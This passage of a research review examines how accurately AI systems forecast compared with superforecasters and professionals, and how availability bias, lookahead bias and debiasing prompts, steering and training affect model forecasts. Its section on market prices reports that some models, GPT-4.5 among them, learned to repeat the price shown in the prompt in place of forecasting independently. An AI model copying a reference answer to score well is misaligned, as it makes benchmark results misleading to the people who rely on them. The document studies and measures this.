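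The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top AI system came from Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The Institute tested whether each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and found p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it, because many of the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

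The Institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its caveats. It has to extrapolate from 2024 through a chain of models that answered overlapping questions, and the extrapolation gets less reliable every month. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the extrapolation by giving people and AI systems ("bots") the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, formed a team from the ten bots that did best on other questions, and combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

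100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) published the newest comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
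| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, on geometric average, than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The professionals were ahead again, but by a margin well within what chance could produce. Ranked individually, they still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten.

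These scores come from specialised systems that search the web, query several models and combine the answers. In the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. In the spring the best bot that used a single standard prompt finished 18th of 173. Someone who asks a chatbot about a burglary is using something closer to that bot, so the near tie with professionals may not apply to the chatbot's advice.

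de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, and suggests a reason for their success that bears on availability. An AI agent can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies where a person would rely on judgement. That would be a good defence against availability, but de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting firm, offers no data on how often agents do it.

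### Copied market prices

For market questions, ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets models see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that some models had learned to repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994. It submitted the exact price in its prompt on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

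Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, made this one of its two main objections to the July announcement. The other was the age of the human forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* complained that the Institute had not said whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repackage prices. The company has an interest in the answer, but the 0.994 figure came from the Institute itself. That figure is for GPT-4.5, not the systems that led in July.

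According to Bastani and colleagues, Cassi's system makes its own forecast, compares it with the price and, if the two differ a lot, has a language model review and adjust the forecast. An earlier version with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than the same version without it.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) reanalysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days more recent than the one in the prompt, so Dominus is not quite right to say that these 442 lost to the price they were shown. The later price is also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084.

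Dominus also made the fairer comparison, using the Brier Index, on which a higher score is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Answering 50% every time scores 50, and copying the price in the prompt would have scored 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93. The superforecasters scored about 75.6 and Cassi's best system about 76.6.

Those two were also the only entries that came close to beating the due-date price convincingly. Dominus argues that their results need no correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This argument is fair for the superforecasters but weak for Cassi, because the Institute singled out Cassi's system for ranking first on largely the same forecasts that the reanalysis used. The evidence that the system improves on the market is therefore suggestive at best.

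*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a company preprint, reports a worse result for general-purpose models. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, the information these models added to the market price stayed close to zero and did not increase with model size. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much, although in only one round.

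The Institute does not seem to have replied to Good Judgment directly, but its published methods contain much of an answer. It scores forecasts against the market price on the due date, so a model that copies that price gets no credit for beating the market. It also keeps a Baseline leaderboard for models without prices, news or other tools, though it told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard. Dominus compared the Institute's own models on the same questions with and without the price. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than the score for answering 50% every time.

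Retiring the Baseline leaderboard would remove useful evidence of availability distortion. Suppose a model would give a 25% chance to a frightening event without seeing the market's price of 5%. If it sees the price and copies it, it submits 5% and its score contains no sign of the distortion. But no market prices the risk to one user's house, so the model could still give that user an estimate five times too high.

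A model that follows the market will also repeat any overreaction by traders. Good Judgment gives the example of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures traders shifted towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and the Federal Reserve did raise rates. The company chose this example from its own successes, so it is weak evidence that superforecasters resist such news in general, but it does show that a market price can be a poor reference value just after a shock.

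### What a distortion costs in the average score

If an event has a true chance p and a model gives it a probability f, the expected Brier score for that question is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because even a forecaster who knows the true chance can't know the outcome. The other term is how much the error adds to the total.

Suppose that 10 of 100 questions concern vivid events, each with a true chance of 5%, and that a model gives each of them 25%. The error of 0.20 worsens the expected score on each vivid question by its square, 0.04, and the average over all 100 questions by 0.004. That is a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, and about three months of progress at the rate the Institute measured. The table shows how much other distortions worsen the score.

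| Share of questions affected | Estimates 5 points too high | 10 points too high | 20 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.00075 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

As the bottom row shows, a model whose forecasts were all 20 points too high would score 0.04 worse, and could match the superforecasters only if it were far better than them in other ways. Matching them is therefore good evidence against a large, general overestimate like the one Lu and Zhang found in small models that read the news, but poor evidence against a distortion confined to vivid events.

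The current data are also too noisy to reliably show a penalty of 0.004. Dominus calculated a 95% interval of −0.040 to −0.006 for the adjusted score of Cassi's system on market questions, a margin of about 0.017 either way. Luck on the vivid questions adds further noise. If two or more of the ten vivid events happen, which has a 9% chance, the model that said 25% beats an otherwise identical model that said 5%.

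Metaculus's logarithmic score penalises the same distortion more heavily, by about 14 points on each vivid question, or 1.4 points averaged over the whole set. But the spring result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and the summer p-value implies a margin of about 6. Bots could lose 1.4 points through availability, gain them back through faster research and still tie with the professionals.

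A calibration check on the whole set could also miss the problem, because the average forecast would be only 2 percentage points too high. But a forecast of 25% when the true probability is 5% is a serious error for a user. Someone deciding whether to insure against a £10,000 loss would estimate the expected loss at £2,500 instead of £500.

### Splitting the questions by coverage

To find such a distortion, a researcher could check calibration separately for heavily and lightly covered events. For each group, the researcher would subtract the share of events that happened from the average forecast, and then compare the two results:

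distortion = (average forecast − share that happened) for heavily covered events − the same difference for lightly covered events

Subtracting the result for lightly covered events removes any general tendency to forecast too high. If forecasts were 12 points too high for heavily covered events and 4 points too high for lightly covered ones, heavy coverage would be associated with an extra 8 points of overestimation.

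The count of articles has to stop on the day of the forecast, because events that happen get more coverage afterwards. Thirty printings of one agency report should count as one article, or the researcher should record the counts with and without reprints and test which one is more closely related to the error. The groups should contain events of similar probability, because otherwise the general shrinking of estimates towards the middle could look like an effect of coverage. Human raters should separately judge how vivid each event is, because some heavily covered events, such as interest-rate decisions, frighten few people.

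A large distortion can be detected without an enormous sample. Suppose a model gives 25% to vivid events with a true chance of 5%. With ten such questions, most likely none of the events will happen, but that would also occur 6% of the time if 25% were correct. With 40 questions, about two of the events should happen, and the chance of two or fewer would be only about one in a thousand if 25% were correct. Detecting an error of 5 points instead of 20 would take a few hundred questions. Questions on the same news story provide less evidence, because one development can settle all of them.

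No published study seems to have done this analysis for language models. Lu and Zhang grouped questions by the number of articles retrieved, but did not report how often the events in each group happened. Karkar and Chopra separated politics from sport and entertainment, but topic is only a rough proxy for news coverage. Dominus grouped forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%. The average forecaster's results against the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, almost nine times the 0.004 in the example. A single average can therefore hide large differences, although this grouping is unrelated to news coverage.

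Most of the necessary data already exist. The Institute publishes its forecasts, and more than 3,000 of its market questions have resolved, about half of them with a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. A researcher would only have to count the articles about each question and find volunteers to rate vividness. The Baseline forecasts would be the best starting point because those models could not copy a market price. They also had no news, so the analysis would measure only what they absorbed in training.

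Another comparison uses dataset questions about riots in particular countries, since the international press covers some countries much more than others. If two countries had similar numbers of riots and the model overestimated the number only in the more heavily covered one, availability would be a plausible cause. The main weakness is that the riot counts come largely from media reports, so they may miss riots where few reporters work.

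### Tests on past events

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so many researchers backtest models on events that have already happened. This risks lookahead bias, because the outcome may appear in the model's training data or in retrieved text. A common precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) examined whether models follow this instruction.

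One of their prompts sets the date at 15 May 2005 and gives the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth and inflation. It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks for the interest rate a year later. Kimi K2 reasoned from the rate rises of the 1990s and forecast 5.0%, which was exactly the rate in May 2006. Because its argument was sensible, this one correct answer can't show whether the model worked out the rate or remembered it.

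Their first test therefore compares two prompts that contain the same economic figures and the same instruction to ignore anything after May 2002. The prompts differ only in the date of the forecast, which one of them sets far in the future, beyond the model's release. The model can't have learned what happened to interest rates in a year that has not come yet. If it ignores its later knowledge as instructed, the invented date should make no difference. The researchers run each prompt many times, and a clear difference between the two sets of forecasts suggests lookahead bias.

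Their other test concerns background knowledge. A model asked about 2005 has read about that year's policies, speeches and worries, even if it does not recall the outcome. A model asked about next year will have much less of this context, so its results for 2005 may overstate its future performance. In this test, the instruction allows knowledge up to the real forecast date, 15 May 2005, and the researchers again compare forecasts under the real and invented dates. If the model has passed the first test, a difference between these forecasts points to its background knowledge.

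All the models failed both tests. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that passing would not have proved that a backtest was clean. A failure can also be hard to interpret, because an odd date might change a forecast for reasons unrelated to memory. For instance, a model might become more cautious when the latest knowledge it may use is decades old.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured memory more directly in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked whether the company's share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down".

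Recall was substantial for the years covered by the model's training data, which ended in December 2023, and almost zero for 2024. The most striking case is Kodak, whose shares rose as much as 318% on 29 July 2020 after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company's name and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

The researchers then asked whether recall made the model's forecasts look better. The model read a news headline and predicted the effect on the next day's share price, and they fitted

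return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

A positive d means that forecasts were more accurate where the model remembered more, a sign of lookahead bias. On average, a forecast one step more positive was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. Where recall was one standard deviation stronger, that difference was 0.067 points larger, an increase of about a third. This increase disappeared for 2024, after the training data ended. A second test predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of their calls with investors and found the same pattern, with a smaller increase of about 12%.

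This is the closest published work to a split by how well known an event is, and it points to a serious problem for backtests of availability. The model probably recalled the Kodak story so well because the story received intense coverage. Gao and colleagues did not count articles, so the general link between coverage and recall is an inference. If the link holds, a model will look most accurate in a backtest on heavily covered events, where availability would otherwise distort its judgements most.

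If a model remembers how an event turned out, that memory can hide a recency effect or make one appear where there is none. For example, Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss on 8 March 2023, and regulators closed it two days later. Suppose a researcher gives a model the news up to 9 March and asks how likely the bank is to fail within a week. The model answers 70% with the latest article and 20% without it. The researcher might conclude that the model gives too much weight to the newest report, when the article may have prompted it to recall the collapse.

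Suppose the researcher then asks, as of 13 March, whether the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates later that month. Traders had begun to doubt that it would, but the model answers 90%. This estimate does not seem to have been distorted by a frightening and very recent event, but the model may only be recalling that the rate went up.

Changing the order of the articles in the prompt does not solve this. A model that is certain of the outcome will give nearly the same answer in any order, so the researcher will find no recency effect even if the model has a strong one on unfamiliar questions. Removing events the model recalls would help, but many of these are probably the heavily covered events needed for the comparison. The safest method is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. Few such questions exist when a model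 is new, and by the time enough have resolved, developers have usually released a newer model.

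## Prompts and training meant to reduce the distortion

Resolved questions can also show whether an attempt to improve a model's forecasts worked. The easiest method to try is a debiasing prompt, an instruction added to the question to reduce a bias. It can warn the model about the bias, give it a reasoning procedure, or change the form of the answer, for example from a probability to a frequency. People who run a model on their own computers can also alter its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Developers can train the model further, which changes its weights, or parameters.

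Only two published studies seem to have tested a prompt on questions labelled as tests of availability bias. In *A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a two-sentence instruction affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently. Knipper and colleagues got fewer biased answers by adding detail to their prompts, but the extra detail made models up to 8.8% worse on one of the other biases. The rest of the evidence comes from general forecasting questions or tests of other biases.

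### Warnings

Someone warned that people overestimate how often dramatic deaths occur still has to decide which of their own estimates are too high, and by how much. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave students this warning, and they did no better than students who were not warned. A model has a further problem if the distortion comes from training, because a prompt that asks how often people die in tornadoes contains no vivid story for the model to discount.

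*CogBias* includes a warning, written for this bias, that vivid, recent or emotionally striking events are easier to recall, but that "ease of recall does not reliably reflect true frequency or likelihood." The researchers used this warning to study and alter activations, but did not test whether it improves a model's answers. They ran their prompt tests with other wording on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For judgement questions, the instruction was to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes.

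That instruction lowered accuracy on the judgement questions by 4.4 percentage points. A similar instruction lowered accuracy on the information-processing tasks by 1.1 points. Instructions did help with social stereotypes (5.9 points), and they greatly reduced how often the models picked whichever survey answer came first.

Neither of the two falls is a result about availability. *CogBias* lists availability under information processing, but its tasks for that family ask a model to choose the better of two AI answers, shown in both orders, so they measure the effect of presentation order. The judgement questions come from the Munich prompt pairs, and some are about recent cases. In one, a manager estimates the chance that a new product will fail after reading about another company's recent failure. But the researchers give no separate result for such questions, and they state that their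 benchmark does not cover availability. They name the five biases that the instruction reduced most and the five that it worsened most, out of 30. Availability is on neither list, so if they included it, its accuracy changed by between −11.6 and +4.5 points.

The scoring may explain why the instruction backfired. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the control prompt, which left out the recent case. Another company's failure is an objective fact, so a model that relies on objective facts may give it more weight and score lower as a result.

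Warnings have had mixed effects on recent models too. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026), four models estimated the value of the same cheap necklace in different photographs. Claude Fable 5 valued it 3.32 times as highly in formal photographs as in "yard" photographs, and a debiasing instruction reduced the ratio to 2.58. The instruction had no reliable effect on GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 or Kimi K3, although the study had at most ten answers per condition and could have missed a moderate effect.

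Warnings worked better in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which tested models that grade answers. When the prompt named and described the bias, Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on a test of authority bias (undue trust in claims of authority) rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. A model that ignored the claim of authority completely would get full marks on such a test, but a model estimating the risk of burglary should give a little weight to a burglary at a neighbour's house.

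### Reasoning procedures

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, ran the broadest test of forecasting prompts. They took 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered every question with each of 38 prompts, without being given any news. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed one thing. The table shows how some of these 37 prompts changed the Brier score relative to the control. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

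| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 45.3% |
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 42.7% |
| State the historical frequency first, then adjust | −0.011 | 42.8% |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 43.5% |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% |
| Warning about anchoring | +0.001 | 44.1% |
| Warning about round numbers | +0.011 | 47.9% |
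| Start from a prior and update it with each piece of information | +0.030 | 47.6% |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick the best | +0.033 | 47.0% |

The gains were small. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so the best prompt improved them by only about 6%. In the main analysis, which accounted for the same questions and models recurring under every prompt, no prompt was significantly better than the control. In a simpler analysis that treated about 390 forecasts per prompt as independent, the gains were significant for the frequency prompt (0.019), the base-rate prompt (0.016) and a prompt to identify a general principle first (0.015). The main analysis is more trustworthy because forecasts on the same question are not independent.

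Its p-values seem too high, however. The result for the frequency prompt has a z-value of −2.56, which gives an uncorrected p of 0.010 and about 0.13 after the standard correction for testing 37 prompts. Schoenegger and colleagues report 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one, so they seem to have applied the correction twice. With a single correction, the frequency prompt still misses the usual threshold, but by much less.

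The study was also too small to detect whether a prompt corrected the availability distortion. The standard error for each prompt was about 0.005, and correcting a 20-point overestimate on one question in ten would improve a model's score by only 0.004.

Some of the gains may come simply from lower forecasts. Across the 37 prompts, the average forecast and the change in Brier score have a correlation of 0.66 (0.65 without the two worst prompts), so prompts that lowered forecasts tended to help. Many ForecastBench questions resolve no, so the gains don't necessarily mean that the models weighed evidence better, as with Lu and Zhang's cautious prompt.

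The poor result for Bayesian reasoning is surprising, since Bayes' rule is the correct way to update a probability. The average forecast was 19.9 points from 50% with the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13.4 with the control prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. Another possible cause is that the prompt asked for a new estimate after every piece of information, but the models had only information they could produce themselves. A model that updates on each consideration it writes down could be making an availability error, because it treats whatever it generates most readily as evidence.

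A second study on the same questions tested 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis. Combining the base-rate and frequency instructions lowered the average forecast to 38.4% but improved the Brier score by only 0.004, so lowering forecasts helps only up to a point. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the base-rate instruction gave no gain.

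One prompt in the second study, which superforecasters had written for ForecastBench, clearly worsened forecasts, by 0.023 on the Brier score. With this prompt, the model gives the odds of the event, lists two or three related statements, gives the odds of the event if each statement were true, and then gives overall odds. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%.

The forecasts may be high because the procedure has no step for estimating how likely the related statements are. Suppose a minister has a 70% chance of resigning if a second undeclared loan comes to light and a 10% chance otherwise. If the chance of a second loan coming to light is 10%, the overall probability of resignation is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%. A model that has just written "70%" next to a dramatic scenario, without noting how unlikely the scenario is, could easily give a forecast far above 16%.

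Bini and colleagues found that telling models to act as rational investors helped modestly, but a longer, four-step procedure for rational choice did not.

### The form of the answer

The frequency prompt changes both the reasoning and the form of the answer, since the model has to consider 100 cases instead of one. Another common suggestion is to ask for several estimates and average them, as one would with forecasts from a crowd. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested this on probability problems with exact answers and found that it often made the estimates worse.

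A typical problem of this type gives a base rate of 10% and a test that detects 90% of true cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of people without the condition. Out of 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the condition test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 without it, so someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the condition. In one part of the study, four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6) answered such problems in four formats. The table shows the average distance from the correct posterior in percentage points.

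| Format | Average error |
|---|---|
| One answer, given directly | 5.05 |
| One answer, after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 |
| Several estimates, each with a weight | 10.51 |

Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.0). When Jhang averaged the same estimates without the weights, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so almost all of the increase came from asking for weights rather than from using them.

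Using several estimates did help with another type of problem, where the prompt gives the same rates as either successes or failures. The error fell from 7.89 points to 0.08, or to 2.13 with weighted estimates. Step-by-step arithmetic again did best, with an error of zero.

These results apply only when the prompt supplies the numbers, as in the hospital-pump example. Jhang tested base rates, framing, anchoring, hindsight, conjunctions and a preference for the default option, but not availability. When a user describes a burglary without giving any rates, the model has to estimate the base rate itself, and if that estimate is distorted, the answer will be too, even if the arithmetic is correct.

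### Activations

To alter activations, the researchers behind *CogBias* first needed a direction that corresponds to a bias. They gave a model many questions in two versions, one with guidance to trust a mental shortcut and one with guidance to distrust it. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations for each version and took the difference, v. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of v from its activations h:

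new h = h − α × v

Here α sets the strength. On Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%.

The result is much weaker than it sounds. The version meant to encourage trust in easily recalled events also includes the warning that they "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are", so the two versions for this bias hardly differ in meaning. The tasks used to measure the effect were again about presentation order.

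Random directions worked nearly as well as extracted ones. On these order tasks, the extracted direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 in Llama and 0.117 in Qwen, and a random direction lowered it by 0.087 and 0.100. None of the study's eight comparisons between extracted and random directions showed a significant difference. Most of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model in any way.

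The disturbance also hurt performance on other tasks. At the strengths needed for judgement questions, Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks fell by 19.0 points, and its score on one medical test fell by 50.5. Llama lost less than a point on average at a strength of 0.1, but that strength reduced bias by only 5 to 9%, and larger reductions required strengths from 1.6 to 3.0. In an early trial with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. That trial may have steered different layers, but a model that can no longer answer easy questions may also look less biased on a test of order.

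*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) set the strength more fairly, using the value that corrected as many biased answers as possible while preserving at least 90% of those that were already right. At that strength, the method had only a modest effect.

### Weights

Training has produced the largest improvements, although none of it was aimed at availability. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 to judge biological hypotheses from experimental results. For two of the three trained versions, the reward for each answer was one minus its squared error, so a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true belief.

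Before training, Qwen3 did not have a significantly better Brier score than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Neither did the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The best trained version of Qwen3 scored 0.177. It ranked true hypotheses above false ones in 82% of pairs, compared with about 75% for Claude Opus 5 and 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training also brought the size of the model's updates closer to what the outcomes justified.

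Igoe and colleagues also tried a prompt, which takes fewer resources than training. They told models to start from a prior of 50%, the true base rate in the data. Calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Mathematically adjusting the finished probabilities improved calibration nearly as much as training did, but it can't change how the hypotheses are ranked and it requires questions with known answers.

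A model trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third kept between 26% and 70% of the benefit of training, depending on the area. It still gave probabilities on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses.

Training on ordinary forecasting questions would do little to correct an availability distortion, since few of the questions may involve vivid events. A better training set would pair vivid and dull events of the same true frequency and include recent cases that differ in how informative they are. Gao and colleagues were able to remove most of a model's extrapolation by fine-tuning because they could calculate the best forecast for every practice question. The best forecast could also be calculated for invented problems about pumps and burglaries, though a model trained on them would then need testing on real risks.

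### When a correction goes too far

A debiasing method can also make a model discount good evidence. Jhang used prompts that described an everyday situation, stated that a certain outcome had happened, and asked how probable that outcome was. The correct answer is 100%. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, its average error was 10.7 points larger. The format presumably led it to spread its estimates out, even though the prompt had stated the outcome. Claude Sonnet 5.5 became 4.2 points more accurate with the same format, so the problem depends on the model.

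An instruction to ignore information can also make models overcorrect. In another part of the study, models estimated the probability of an outcome before learning what happened. In a separate conversation, the prompt disclosed that the outcome had occurred and instructed the model to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. People who learn an outcome usually give estimates that are too high, which is called hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates on average than they had before. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points. Jhang does not identify the cause of the low estimates, but one possible cause is that the models had seen the public test questions in training.

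A prompt that warns a model about recent events could make its estimate too low when a recent event is relevant evidence. If three houses on one street have been broken into this month, a burglar may be working there. A model that has learned to dismiss all such reports as anecdotal would underestimate the residents' risk.

To check for this, a test needs some cases where the recent event is informative and some where it is not. Jhang did something similar for anchoring, presenting the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. For availability, the uninformative case could be last Tuesday's pump failure, which the hospital group's record already includes, and the informative case could be the first failure in the new batch of parts that may be faulty. The table shows invented answers for a model given three different prompts.

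| Prompt | Old failure mentioned again (correct answer 2%) | First failure in a new batch (correct answer 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4% | 20% |
| Warning that works | 2% | 12% |
| Warning that overshoots | 2% | 4% |

Testing only the old failure would give the last two prompts the same score. The difference between the columns is not enough either, because it is largest for the prompt without a warning. The test needs to compare each answer with its own reference value. It should also include recent good news and questions that mention no recent event. If a warning lowers the estimates for questions that mention no recent event, it has only made the model more reluctant to give high probabilities.

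### The prompt with the best support

The evidence favours a short request for a frequency or a base rate. These two prompts had the best results of the 37 in the forecasting study. They are also plausible remedies because they direct the model to the whole group of similar cases, including the uneventful ones that few people write about. Combining them did not help further. Warnings and requests for weighted estimates have less support. If the prompt contains the relevant numbers, the model should also show its arithmetic.

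A user can go further by asking for the base rate before mentioning the incident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar method on disputes in which one side was the user's. Each model received the answer of a copy of itself that did not know which side was the user's. The two models followed this answer in 85% and 79% of cases. They still showed some favouritism towards the user, but much less than when they were only instructed to be impartial. The woman with the burgled neighbour could ask for the yearly burglary rate in her area in one conversation, then start another with that figure and her story.

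The prompt below adapts the frequency question for a single conversation. It uses 1,000 cases instead of 100 because many risks that frighten people have a probability below 1%. Its third sentence is meant to prevent double-counting and overcorrection, but nobody has tested it.

> Out of 1,000 similar cases, in how many would this event happen? Start from that number. Adjust it only for facts about this case that the number does not already reflect, and name each of those facts. Then give a single probability.
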